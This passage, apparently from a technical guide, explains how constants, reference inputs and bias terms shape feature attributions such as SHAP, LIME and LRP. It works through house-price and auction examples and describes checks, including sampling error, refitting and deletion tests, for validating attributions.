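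These corrected scores measure something different from a contribution. With a tolerance of zero, no single feature guarantees the example house's price, so area and age each score 0.5, although area contributes +40,000 and age −10,000. The scores have no unit or sign, and they depend on the tolerance. Suppose houses in the town are between 50 and 150 m² and up to 40 years old. Once area is fixed, age can move the price by at most 30,000 from the prediction. With a tolerance of 30,000, area alone is sufficient, so area scores 1 and age scores 0. With a tolerance of 29,000, both score 0.5 again.

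Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on 11 classification datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top-ranked features. They report essentially no correlation, which fits some of the datasets, such as the images of handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0. But the average was 0.84 for the iris flower data, where the two rankings were similar.

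Supporters of SHAP have mainly defended it by citing its track record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. They are right that these successes do not refute the counterexamples, but the successes are some evidence that SHAP's failures do not make it unreliable in every application.

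A better defence is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Shapley values divide the difference between the prediction and the base value among the features. Huang and Marques-Silva consider this defence and reply that they cannot see what meaning the values could have that would not mislead people, but this division is such a meaning. In the regression tree, the prediction is 0.25 above the average, and knowing that x₂ = 1 does raise the expected output. The counterexamples do refute a claim that Huang and Marques-Silva quote from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper, that the contributions will reflect any effect a feature has on the output. In the tree, x₁ alone determines the prediction, yet its contribution is zero. A reader who needs to know which feature values guarantee a prediction therefore needs a minimal sufficient set, which the sizes of the contributions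 cannot identify.

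## When a large constant makes up most of the prediction

The model predicts a price of 410,000 for the example house, which is the sum of a base value of 380,000 and contributions of +40,000 for area and −10,000 for age. The size of this constant base value depends on what the house is compared with, and the earlier calculations gave three different constants for this one house. Contributions that are small next to the base value therefore don't show that the features hardly matter.

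| Constant | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model intercept | 200,000 | The formula's output for a new house with no floor area |
| Base value | 380,000 | The output for the average house, and here also the average output |
| Surrogate intercept | 372,667 | LIME's estimate for houses outside this house's bins on both features |

The model intercept depends on how the analyst codes the columns. Suppose the table records the year of construction instead of the age, and the current year is 2026. The same model is then

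price = −1,826,000 + 2,000 × area + 1,000 × year built

Every prediction is the same as before, but the intercept is now the output for a house built in year 0 with no floor area. The base value is still 380,000, and the contributions are still +40,000 and −10,000.

The surrogate intercept varies from house to house. For a house in the lowest quarter on both area and age, it would be 398,000 instead of 372,667. The base value is the same for every house unless the background data change.

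### Shares of the prediction and of the deviation

A percentage of the prediction is not a safe measure of a contribution's size, and neither is a percentage of the prediction's deviation from the base value. For the example house, the base value is 93% of the prediction and area's contribution is 9.8% of it. As percentages of the deviation of 30,000, area's contribution is 133% and age's is −33%.

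Suppose someone adds a million to every price in the training data and retrains the model. The intercept, the base value and the prediction all rise by a million. The Shapley contributions don't change, because the formula uses only differences between outputs, and the million cancels in each difference. But area's share of the prediction falls from 9.8% to 2.8%.

A change of unit can have the same effect. The climate network's prediction of 15.4°C was 1.3 degrees above its pre-industrial reference. That difference is 8% of the prediction in degrees Celsius but less than 0.5% in kelvin, because the Kelvin scale starts 273 degrees lower.

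Shares of the deviation do not change under such a shift, but they become extreme when contributions nearly cancel. In the example, area contributes +40,000 whatever the house's age. If the house were 59 years old, age would contribute −39,000, so the deviation would be 1,000 and area's share would be 4,000%. At 60 years, the deviation would be zero and the share undefined. At 61 years, the share would be −4,000%.

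Dividing by the sum of the absolute contributions avoids both problems and gives area 80% and age 20% for the original house. But these shares depend on how many columns describe the same thing. With the two near-duplicate area columns that contributed +100,000 and −60,000, age's share would drop to 6%. Comparing a contribution in currency with the spread of the predictions or with the model's typical error is more reliable than using any of these percentages.

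A smaller constant does not mean a better explanation. When the house is compared with similar houses on the market, the base value rises to 395,000, or 96% of the prediction. The contributions shrink, but a buyer is more likely to want this comparison.

### Zero as the reference

Using zero as the reference for both features would reduce the constant to 200,000, with +240,000 for area and −30,000 for age. The features would then seem to account for far more of the price, but only because the house is being compared with a new house with zero area.

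Many implementations of gradient methods use an all-zeros reference, as Sarpong and Commey note. What zero means then depends on how the analyst scaled the columns. Suppose the smallest house in the data has 50 m² and the newest is zero years old. Gradient × input would explain the same prediction in three ways:

| Scaling of the columns | House at zero | Output at zero | Area | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
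| None | 0 m², new | 200,000 | +240,000 | −30,000 |
| Smallest value to 0, largest to 1 | 50 m², new | 300,000 | +140,000 | −30,000 |
| Standardised | 100 m², 20 years | 380,000 | +40,000 | −10,000 |

In the Lorenz-63 system, the state with all three variables at zero is an equilibrium that the system never visits in its normal motion. Higgs and colleagues point out that gradient × input explains departures from this state when applied in the original coordinates. Two of the variables therefore receive little attribution near the centre of the system's path, where both are close to zero, even though small changes in them alter the forecast most there.

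Zero can still be a sensible reference when it describes a real situation. In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) recommend using the minimum of every feature as the reference for checking a turbine model's overall behaviour. Without wind, a turbine produces no power, so engineers can read the contributions as parts of the total output.

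### Bias terms

The house formula is equivalent to a neural network with a single neuron and a bias of 200,000. The gradient × input scores on the unscaled columns add up to 210,000. The remaining 200,000 of the prediction comes from the bias, and the scores don't explain it.

Relevance propagation (LRP) leaves the same gap when its rule includes the bias. Without the bias, it has to divide the whole 410,000 between the two features in the ratio 240 to −30:

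area: 410,000 × 240/210 ≈ +468,600

age: 410,000 × −30/210 ≈ −58,600

The rule nearly doubles the amount assigned to age, although the constant of 200,000 has nothing to do with age. The distortion grows when the features' terms nearly cancel. For a 50 m² house that is 95 years old, the terms are +100,000 for area and −95,000 for age, and the prediction is 205,000. The same rule would assign +4.1 million to area and −3.9 million to age.

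Sarpong and Commey list LRP with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT as methods whose scores sum to the prediction's deviation from the base value. But when LRP's rule leaves out biases, its scores sum to the whole prediction. The two sums differ by the base value, which at 380,000 is most of the predicted price.

Letzgus and colleagues suggest checking the total on a copy of the network with all biases set to zero. This can reveal a programming error, but it doesn't show how the real network's biases affected the scores.

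### Centred and uncentred effects in LIME

In LIME without bins, a feature's effect also depends on whether the feature is measured from zero or from its mean. The uncentred effect is the coefficient times the feature's value, and the centred effect is the coefficient times the difference between that value and the mean. For the house, area's effect is +240,000 uncentred and +40,000 centred, but the coefficients and the surrogate's predictions are the same in both cases.

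The manual page *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)* for the Python toolbox PiML shows uncentred and centred effects for one prediction of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day has the largest uncentred effect of any feature. Centring moves all but a negligible part of that effect into the intercept, because the row is for 11 am, which is close to the average hour in the data.

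Centring is the toolbox's default, and it usually gives more useful numbers. The uncentred effect compares 11 am with midnight, which is hour zero only because the clock starts there. The centred effect compares 11 am with the average hour, which is also a poor reference because rentals peak when people travel to and from work. Comparing the row with copies of itself at other hours is a better way to learn how 11 am differs from the rest of the day.

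### The starting score of boosted trees

A boosted ensemble adds the outputs of its trees to a starting estimate. The XGBoost documentation describes this estimate, base_score, as "also known as the global bias, or the intercept". H2O uses a similar label, "model bias", for the base value in its Shapley output. The word "bias" alone therefore does not show whether a constant is the starting estimate or the base value.

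XGBoost has changed how it sets the starting score several times. Older versions used 0.5 unless the user chose another number. Since version 2.0, XGBoost has been able to estimate the score from the training targets. According to the *3.0.3 Patch Release* (2025), a newer method bases it on the mean of the targets for objectives derived from generalised linear models, such as Poisson and gamma regression. The *3.1.3 Patch Release* (2026) records that models with several outputs have had a separate starting score for each output since September 2025. It also lists an October 2025 correction to how the SHAP calculation handles these scores. The *3.4.1 Patch Release* (August 2026) lists no further change.

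The base value is the starting score plus the average output of the trees. Suppose an old version of XGBoost starts a house-price model at 0.5, the average price is 380,000, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each tree then closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to the average price. The average prediction is about 247,500 after 10 trees and within about 10 of 380,000 after 100. This is why the XGBoost documentation can say that the starting score makes little difference after enough iterations.

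Newer versions start a squared-error model at the mean price, so the starting score and the base value are often almost equal. If the analyst changes the background data, only the base value changes. With the comparable houses as the background, the base value is 395,000, while the starting score is still 380,000.

XGBoost can also build linear models, whose contributions have used a different reference from those of tree models. According to XGBoost's *predict.xgb.Booster.Rd*, a help file from an older version of the R package, the contributions for a tree model sum to the prediction minus the model's expected output, while each contribution for a linear model is the feature's coefficient times its value. For the house, area's contribution would therefore be about +40,000 with a tree model and +240,000 with a linear one.

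A large constant can also mislead when an analyst trains one model on top of another. XGBoost lets users supply the first model's predictions as a starting point for each row, in place of base_score. If the first model predicts 400,000 for a house and the second adds 10,000, the second model's contributions explain only that adjustment. The large constant contains everything the first model learned, so the analyst has to explain that model separately.

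### Asking why the price is not 1,000

A seller may know which amount to compare a prediction with but not which inputs to use as the reference. In the auction example from Letzgus and colleagues, bids of 1,100 and 900 received Shapley contributions of 650 and 450 relative to bids of zero. If the seller will not accept less than 1,000, the seller needs to explain only the 100 above that minimum, and only the first bidder contributed to it.

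To get this answer, the seller has to change either the reference bids or the function. Subtracting 1,000 from the model's output doesn't work because, by the constant-shift argument, it changes the constant to −1,000 and leaves the contributions at 650 and 450.

| Reference and function | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Bids of 0 and 0 | +650 | +450 |
| Bids of 0 and 0, with 1,000 subtracted | +650 | +450 |
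| Bids of 1,000 and 900 | +100 | 0 |
| Bids of 0 and 1,000 | +150 | −50 |
| Bids of 0 and 0, clipped at 1,000 | +100 | 0 |

Many pairs of bids give a price of exactly 1,000, and different pairs can give different contributions when used as the reference. Averaging the contributions over several of these pairs reduces the influence of any one choice but takes more computation.

Clipping keeps the original reference and replaces the output with max(0, price − 1,000). The second bid of 900 then has no effect, whether or not the first bid is present. This suits the auction, where a price below 1,000 means no sale. Clipping requires the comparison amount to lie between the output at the reference and the prediction.

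For the house, clipping at the average price of 380,000, with zero area and age as the reference, gives contributions of +45,000 for area and −15,000 for age. These add up to the correct total of 30,000, but the correct contributions relative to the average house are +40,000 and −10,000. Clipping sets every price below 380,000 to the same value, which creates an interaction between area and age that the formula does not have. Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that clipping can introduce some bias.

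### Retraining and restructuring

For LRP, Letzgus and colleagues alter the network instead of the reference. When *retraining* a second network on the shifted predictions, they use only rows whose predictions fall within a chosen range. They also freeze the constant in the last layer, because otherwise the second network could fit the shifted predictions by changing only that constant, which would leave the explanation unchanged.

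The retrained network may also learn a different rule from the original. In a chemistry example, the two networks predicted the energies of molecules about equally well, but when the researchers stretched one bond of a molecule, the predicted energy changed by 1.45 electronvolts in the original network and by 2.46 in the retrained one. An explanation of the retrained network may therefore not apply to the original.

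*Restructuring* leaves the predictions unchanged. It finds a threshold t, caps the output of each neuron in the last hidden layer at t, and rewrites the neurons so that LRP can explain what remains. Letzgus and colleagues write the auction price as a small network:

price = ½ × (sum of the bids) + ½ × (difference between the bids)

The sum is 2,000 and the difference is 200. With t = 100, both become 100, and the output is ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100, the amount above 1,000. The difference between the bids accounted for 100 of the 1,100 before restructuring, and accounts for half of the output afterwards.

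LRP assigns the bidders scores of about 681 and 419 in the original network, with the settings from the paper's experiments and biases left out of the rule. Restructuring the network changes the scores to 93 and 7, close to the desired 100 and 0. Rescaling the original scores to total 100 would give 62 and 38.

Letzgus and colleagues tested both methods on five tabular datasets with 4 to 13 features. They trained a network with 256 hidden neurons on each and used Shapley values with clipping as the standard. The error in the table is the mean squared difference from those values. Random scores with the correct total would have an error of 1. The comparison amount is halfway between the output at zero and the largest output.

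| Dataset | Rescaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of eight numbers | 0.260 | 0.204 | 0.210 |
| Artificial linear data | 0.341 | 0.245 | 0.267 |
| Friedman's artificial nonlinear data | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.124 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.344 | 0.284 | 0.278 |
| Boston house prices | 0.382 | 0.332 | 0.266 |

Across all datasets and three comparison amounts, restructuring reduced the error of rescaling by more than 22% and retraining by 17%. Subtracting an equal part of the comparison amount from every feature was much worse, with errors above 2.8 at the halfway amount in the four datasets with reported figures.

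These 2021 results are encouraging but early. Substantial errors remain. On the Boston data with the highest comparison amount, even restructuring had an error of 0.61, and retraining was practically no better than rescaling. The standard itself uses clipping, which can distort contributions as it did for the house. Restructuring also works only for networks with a suitable last layer. With a dozen columns, an analyst can compute Shapley values directly and choose appropriate reference rows, so these methods are more useful for large networks.

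### Later work with a chosen comparison

Letzgus and Müller applied the same idea to tabular data from wind turbines, using Shapley values without restructuring. They trained a small network to predict a turbine's power from the weather and from its misalignment, the angle between the wind and the direction the turbine faces. They then added artificial misalignment to the data, so they knew how much power the turbine should lose, and tried three references. Estimates of the loss were inaccurate with a zero reference or the average row, and clearly better with a reference that combined no misalignment with the weather expected at the current wind speed.

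An interaction can produce this kind of error. Suppose misalignment reduces output by 80 kW at the current wind speed and has no effect when there is no wind. If the reference has no wind, misalignment gets only half of the interaction, −40 kW, and wind speed gets the rest. If the reference has the current wind speed, misalignment gets the full −80 kW. The reference therefore has to remove the large constant and also hold fixed what the user takes for granted.

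In one February record, a turbine produced about 40 kW more than expected for the wind speed, and the explanation showed that good weather had hidden a loss from misalignment. In a September record, output was about 100 kW below expectation because of the weather, not a fault. Small networks of this kind typically missed the true output by about 34 kW in the same study, so the September deviation is easier to trust than the February one. Letzgus and Müller advise trusting explanations more for rows that the model predicts accurately.

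*BELLA* (2023) also lets the user name a comparison amount, but it returns input changes that would produce that amount instead of contributions. It starts from rows whose outcomes are within 5% of the amount. An analyst could choose background data by filtering the model's predictions in a similar way, so that the base value would be near the comparison amount. Such rows may have little else in common. Houses predicted at about 380,000 include large old ones and small new ones, so the analyst should also match the rows on features such as the district.

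### Finding the cause

Several different problems can make a constant look too large, and each has its own remedy.

| Cause | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reference | The base value describes a case nobody asked about | Choose comparable rows and recompute the contributions |
| Features far from zero | Coefficient × value terms are huge and nearly cancel each other or the intercept | Centre the columns, or use a method with an explicit reference |
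| Chart axis that starts at zero | The bars look tiny, but the contributions are large relative to the spread of predictions | Draw the contributions outward from the base value |
| Poor local fit | LIME's surrogate misses the model's prediction, or its intercept changes with the kernel width or random seed | Adjust the kernel, add altered rows or remove the bins, then check the fit again |
| Model that has learned little | Predictions vary far less than the targets | Improve the model, or state that it predicts little |

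In the year-built formula, for example, the feature's values are far from zero. The year's term is +1,996,000 and the intercept is −1,826,000, yet the house's difference from the average year lowers the predicted price by only 10,000.

A chart's axis can make a contribution hard to see even when the explanation itself is fine. The bar for age is less than 4 millimetres long on a 15-centimetre axis that runs from 0 to 410,000, but 2.5 centimetres long if the axis runs from 370,000 to 430,000. Starting the contribution bars at the base value doesn't exaggerate them, because their lengths remain proportional to the contributions.

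In a poor LIME fit, the intercept can include effects that the coefficients should describe. When a very narrow kernel lets the ridge penalty shrink the coefficients, the intercept moves towards the average prediction nearby. The surrogate may then closely match the prediction being explained but show almost nothing about how the features affect it.

Ruling out a weak model first makes sense, because changing the explanation cannot improve the model. The check is to divide the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the targets on held-out data. If the prediction errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the predictions, the square of this ratio equals R², the share of the variation that the model explains.

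The house predictions have a standard deviation of 61,400. If the standard deviation of sale prices is 70,700, the ratio of the two is 0.87 and R² is about 0.75. If the predictions had a standard deviation of only 10,000, the ratio would be 0.14 and R² about 0.02. Such a model predicts nearly the average price for every house, so the base value will make up most of each prediction however carefully the analyst chooses the reference.

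The cause may be too few trees, too strong a penalty on complexity, or missing features. Some outcomes, such as the cost of one driver's claims next year, are also hard to predict from any available feature. In that case, small contributions accurately describe a model that can do little better than predicting the average. A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the model is good, because predictions that fit noise also vary widely, so the analyst should also check the held-out error.

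## Testing an attribution before relying on it

An attribution can be misleading even when the model has a low held-out error. The software may have explained the wrong output, taken too few samples or compared the row with unsuitable background data. The following checks can catch such problems, and it makes sense to run them in this order.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Add the constant and the contributions, and compare the total with the prediction | Wrong output scale, wrong constant, too few integration steps, rounding errors |
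| Repeat the explanation with new random seeds | Sampling error |
| Draw new background rows | Contributions that depend on which rows the software happened to draw |
| Refit the model and explain the same row again | Contributions that depend on accidents of training |
| Apply a second method with the same reference and output scale | Programming errors, and differences in how the methods treat interactions |
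| Replace the top-ranked features and rerun the model | Rankings that are no better than chance |

Checking the sum takes seconds, but it does not test how the method divided the total among the features. If a programming error swapped the two columns of the example house, area would get −10,000 and age +40,000, and the total would still be 410,000.

### Repeated runs and sampling error

Methods that sample at random give slightly different contributions each time. When the software samples orders of the features, each pass gives one change in output per feature, and the usual formula for an average applies:

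standard error = standard deviation of the changes / √(number of passes)

For the obese smoker in the insurance formula, with the healthy person as the reference, smoking adds 8,000 in half of the orders and 23,000 in the other half. Its true attribution is the average, 15,500. The standard deviation is 7,500, so 100 passes give a standard error of 750 and a 95% interval of about 1,500 either side of the estimate.

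KernelSHAP is harder to analyse because it estimates all the contributions together in one regression. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, derived a formula for a modified version whose estimates are correct on average. With n sampled subsets,

standard error of contribution i = √(Σᵢᵢ / n), where Σ = C × Cov(Z v(Z)) × Cᵀ

Here Z is a list of ones and zeros marking which features are present in a sampled subset, v(Z) is the average output for that subset, and C is a matrix that depends only on the number of features. The software can estimate the covariance from the subsets it has evaluated. For the obese smoker, the standard error is 7,000/√n.

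The original KernelSHAP has no such formula, but Covert and Lee still recommend it. When they explained a census income prediction 250 times, the original's bias was negligible and its variance was much lower than the modified version's. An analyst can estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping, one of three approaches in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023). The analyst resamples the evaluated subsets with replacement many times, recomputes the contributions each time and measures their spread. This takes no further model evaluations.

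Covert and Lee also reduced the variance by pairing each sampled subset with its complement, which contains all the other features. For the obese smoker, every pair consists of {smoking} and {obesity}, so a single pair gives the exact attributions, 15,500 and 7,500.

Covert and Lee stop sampling when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction of the gap between the largest and smallest contributions, and they suggest 1%. If the contributions run from −10,000 to +40,000, the gap is 50,000, so every standard error must be below 500. The software described in *shapr* (2025) adds subsets until it meets a similar rule. When it explains several predictions at once, it requires only the median precision to meet the limit, so nearly half of the explanations may be less precise.

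LIME needs the same check. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that LIME's ranking of features can change considerably with the random noise and the number of altered rows. To address this, Slack and colleagues developed a Bayesian version that estimates the uncertainty of each coefficient. With ordinary LIME, the spread of the coefficients over repeated runs shows the same kind of error.

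This spread is best measured for the row being explained, because an average over many rows can hide unstable ones. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, LIME's explanations were very consistent for fault detection but varied more when a neural network predicted energy use for cases near the boundary between building types.

Running an attribution method repeatedly reveals only its random error. Default LIME estimates a different quantity from the one that follows from the formula and the average house, so averaging a thousand LIME runs for the example house would give −10,667 for age instead of −10,000.

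### What a confidence interval covers

The intervals above describe the error in computing contributions for one model and one set of background rows. With unlimited computing time, they would shrink to zero width, even for a poor model.

A different interval would describe how far a contribution lies from its value under the true regression function, which gives the average outcome for each combination of features. That distance also depends on the amount of training data. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, mention a method by Miftachov and colleagues that gives such intervals for a single row. The method assumes that contributions vary smoothly with the features, and its error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as the sample size n grows.

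Whitehouse and colleagues' intervals are for the average absolute or squared SHAP value over a population, so they don't apply to the SHAP value for one house. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two software packages for conditional Shapley values, shapr, which explains single predictions, and xplainfi, which measures importance across a dataset, also don't provide intervals with proven coverage for those values. An interval printed next to a single SHAP value therefore usually reflects only the computing error.

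### New background rows

An exact algorithm such as interventional TreeSHAP returns the same contributions every time it runs on the same background rows. They may still change considerably with a new sample of rows. For a linear model with R randomly drawn background rows,

standard error = |coefficient| × standard deviation of the feature / √R

Area has a coefficient of 2,000 per m² and a standard deviation of 30 m², so estimating its mean from 100 rows gives its contribution a standard error of 6,000. The example house's +40,000 could have come out as +30,000 or +50,000 with a different sample. For age, the standard error is 1,300. Checking that the base value and contributions add up to the prediction does not reveal this error, because the base value shifts by the opposite amount.

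Oh explained a random forest's predictions ten times, sampling new background rows each time. The scores for features that truly interacted varied by 27% of their average with Oh's method and by 31% with a Shapley interaction index. Scores from an algorithm that takes its reference from the trees did not vary, but only because it did not use the background rows.

Another test changes how the rows are drawn. Oh replaced rows from the whole training set with rows similar to the instance, which approximates the conditional treatment, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.80 to 0.82 for the insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 for Californian house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. A larger sample would not remove such a difference, because the two treatments estimate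 different quantities.

### A refitted model

To run this check, the analyst retrains the model with another random seed or on a resample of the training rows, confirms that its held-out error is about the same, and then explains the same row against the same background data.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of classifiers that gave the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the classifiers' SHAP rankings had a rank correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed with each other far more than tree models agreed with linear ones. Thackshanaramana thinks this is because tree models can learn interactions, which plain linear models cannot.

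The figure may not carry over to regression. Two classifiers count as agreeing if they choose the same label, even if one gives it a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. Two regression models that predict the same price to within a thousand have much less room to differ. But in the house model with two near-duplicate area columns, different fits still split the same total of +40,000 between those columns in very different ways, so the check also shows which contributions are safer to add together.

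When a contribution changes after refitting, each explanation may still accurately describe its own model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns against treating low agreement between attributions as conclusive evidence that the models work differently. A borrower needs the contributions from the model that scored their application, but a researcher drawing conclusions about borrowers in general should rely only on contributions that change little after refitting.

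### A second method

Attribution methods often rank the features of one prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Agreement can be considerably better on small tables. Oh compared SHAP and LIME on 50 predictions from each of two random forests:

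| | Insurance charges | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of the top three features | 0.80 | 0.62 |

A τ of 0.70 means the two methods put about 85% of feature pairs in the same order, and 0.50 means about 75%. The overlap is the number of features in both top threes divided by the number in at least one. If the methods shared all three features for 60% of people and two of the three for the rest, the overlap would average 0.80. Both measures use absolute values, so two methods could score perfectly while giving every feature opposite signs.

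Agreement between methods does not prove that the contributions are correct, because the methods may share a mistake or an unsuitable assumption. With a new house of zero area as the reference, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give the example house +240,000 for area and −30,000 for age. This reference is unsuitable because no buyer would ask for a comparison with a house that has no area. The methods would also agree if the analyst had passed the wrong row to all three.

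Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the obese smoker, gradient × input assigns smoking 23,000 because it counts the whole interaction, while the Shapley value is 15,500 because it counts half. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two such methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That is true of many disagreements, but others may come from bugs, so they should still be checked.

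The most informative comparison is between two programs that should compute the same quantity. For example, KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP should agree to within sampling error if they use the same model output and background rows. If they don't, at least one has a fault or needs more samples. When two methods are meant to differ, the analyst should first match their references and output scales, then check whether interactions explain the remaining difference. A reader who only wants to know whether raising a feature would raise the prediction can raise it and run the model again.

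### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with background values and records how far the prediction moves. If the ranking is good, the first few replacements should move it a long way. Oh deleted features one after another for 50 people in the insurance data and averaged the absolute change in predicted charges over all the steps:

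| Ranking | Average change |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 8,027 dollars |
| LIME | 7,971 dollars |
| Random order | 5,075 dollars |

Both methods beat the random order by almost 60% but differ from each other by less than 1%. The test shows that both found features the model relies on, but it gives no good reason to prefer one method. The random order scores well above zero partly because every order ends with the same features deleted. In this model, any method that ranks smoking first will do well, however it orders the rest.

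Deletion can produce unrealistic rows, just as the interventional treatment can. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically related variables together, so that the altered inputs remain possible. For a house, the analyst could replace the floor area and the number of rooms together.

### Signed contributions in deletion tests

Deletion scores are easier to interpret for classifiers than for regression models. Removing the evidence for a predicted class should lower its probability, whereas removing an important feature from a price model can move the predicted price either way. In *BEExAI*, a benchmark for attribution methods on tabular data, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) describe a test on a model of diamond prices that ignored this difference. They deleted features in order from the largest positive contribution to the largest negative one. The score changed sharply at first,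 hardly at all while they deleted the small contributions, and sharply again when they reached the large negative ones.

They therefore ranked features by the absolute size of their contributions and measured absolute changes in the prediction. This ranking puts large negative contributions near the top, but positive and negative contributions can still cancel during the test. Suppose an additive model gives three features contributions of +40,000, −39,000 and +20,000. The table shows the absolute change in the prediction after each deletion.

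| Order of deletion | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +40,000, −39,000, +20,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 20,667 |
| +40,000, +20,000, −39,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 21,000 | 40,333 |
| Average over all six orders | 33,000 | 26,667 | 21,000 | 26,889 |

The first order correctly ranks the features by size, yet it scores worse than a random order. A better test keeps the signs and compares each change in the prediction with the sum of the deleted features' contributions. Here, deleting the first two features should lower the prediction by 1,000, and it does. This test is exact only for additive models. For example, replacing smoking with its reference value lowers the obese smoker's prediction by 23,000, although the correct Shapley contribution of smoking is 15,500.

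Different scores can also contradict each other. Sithakoul and colleagues trained a neural network on the diamond data and scored six methods. Faithfulness correlation measures how strongly contributions correlate with the effects of deleting features (higher is better). Infidelity measures the contributions' error in predicting the effects of random changes to the input (lower is better).

| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
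|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.884 | 0.102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.838 | 0.100 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.784 | 0.107 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.773 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.728 | 0.101 |
| Saliency (the slope) | 0.302 | 0.098 |

Saliency ranks last on one score and first on the other, although the benchmark classes both as measures of faithfulness. The infidelity scores are too close for their order to mean much. Sithakoul and colleagues also ran their deletion tests on random attributions. This comparison is worth copying because it shows what score a useless explanation would get.

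### Models with known attributions

Researchers who build a model themselves can decide in advance what its attributions should be. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) measures the mean squared error of common methods on small neural networks written by hand, each with one kind of behaviour. Its regression tasks include a weighted sum, an interaction in which a yes-or-no feature changes another feature's weight, and a conflict in which one feature cancels another's effect.

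| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 |
| LIME, without a penalty | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 |

The zeros in the first column are a useful minimum standard, since a method that fails on a weighted sum is probably broken. The other columns depend on the benchmark's convention of setting features to zero in a fixed order. Suppose a numerical feature has a weight of 2 when a yes-or-no feature is "no" and 6 when it is "yes". For a value of 1 and a "yes", the model predicts 6. The benchmark attributes all 6 to the numerical feature and nothing to the other. With zero as the reference, the Shapley values are 4 and 2, and the benchmark counts the difference as error.

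In the conflict task, suppose one feature would add 6 and the other cancels it. The benchmark's expected attributions are +6 and −6, the Shapley values are +3 and −3, and gradient methods give both features zero because the network's slope is zero there. Each pair correctly sums to zero, but the gradient attributions don't show that two large effects cancelled, which many readers would want to know.

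KernelSHAP's error of 0.470 is more worrying, because KernelSHAP estimates the same values as Shapley sampling, whose error was 0.055. The cause is more likely to be too few sampled subsets than the linear surrogate that Lee and colleagues blame, because that surrogate gives exact Shapley values for any model when KernelSHAP fits it to all the subsets.

The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum, a popular attribution library. On a classification task, Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied to the wrong output, and the error was zero after they corrected it.

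An analyst can run a similar test on an ordinary table by replacing the outcome with values computed from a known formula, training the same kind of model, and comparing its attributions with those calculated from the formula. Any difference may come from the model or the attribution method, so it helps to apply the method directly to the formula as well.

### The Lorenz-63 test

In the Lorenz-63 experiment, Higgs and colleagues had a known answer that did not come from a hand-built network. The equations gave them the true slope of each of the three forecast variables with respect to each of the three starting variables. They used these nine slopes to build a separate reference explanation for each family of methods:

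| Reference explanation | Calculation | Matching methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | True slope | Saliency |
| Attribution from an implicit reference | True slope × value | Gradient × input and three LRP rules |
| Attribution from an explicit reference | Average true slope along the path × distance from the reference | Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values |

They then compared all seven methods with these explanations at 500 points. Sign agreement is the share of entries with the correct sign, leaving out the smallest quarter. Magnitude correlation compares absolute sizes.

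| | Matching explanation | Mismatched explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Magnitude correlation | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The matching magnitude scores exclude one LRP rule, α1β0, which passes on only positive contributions and so discards opposing effects. The mismatched sign scores are modest, since random guessing would get about half the signs right. Testing Integrated Gradients against true slopes would make it look poor even when it works correctly.

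The high matching scores also have limited meaning, because each reference explanation uses the formula of a method it tests, or a closely related formula, with the true slopes in place of the network's. The scores are evidence that the network learned roughly the right slopes and that the software applied the formula correctly, but they cannot show which formula suits a user's question.

The system's path forms two lobes joined by a narrow corridor, which helps explain why accurate forecasts did not guarantee correct attributions. In the corridor, small differences in the starting state grow quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others. This makes forecasting harder than on the lobes, but the network's attributions were closer to the physical ones. On the lobes, small differences grow slowly, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well.

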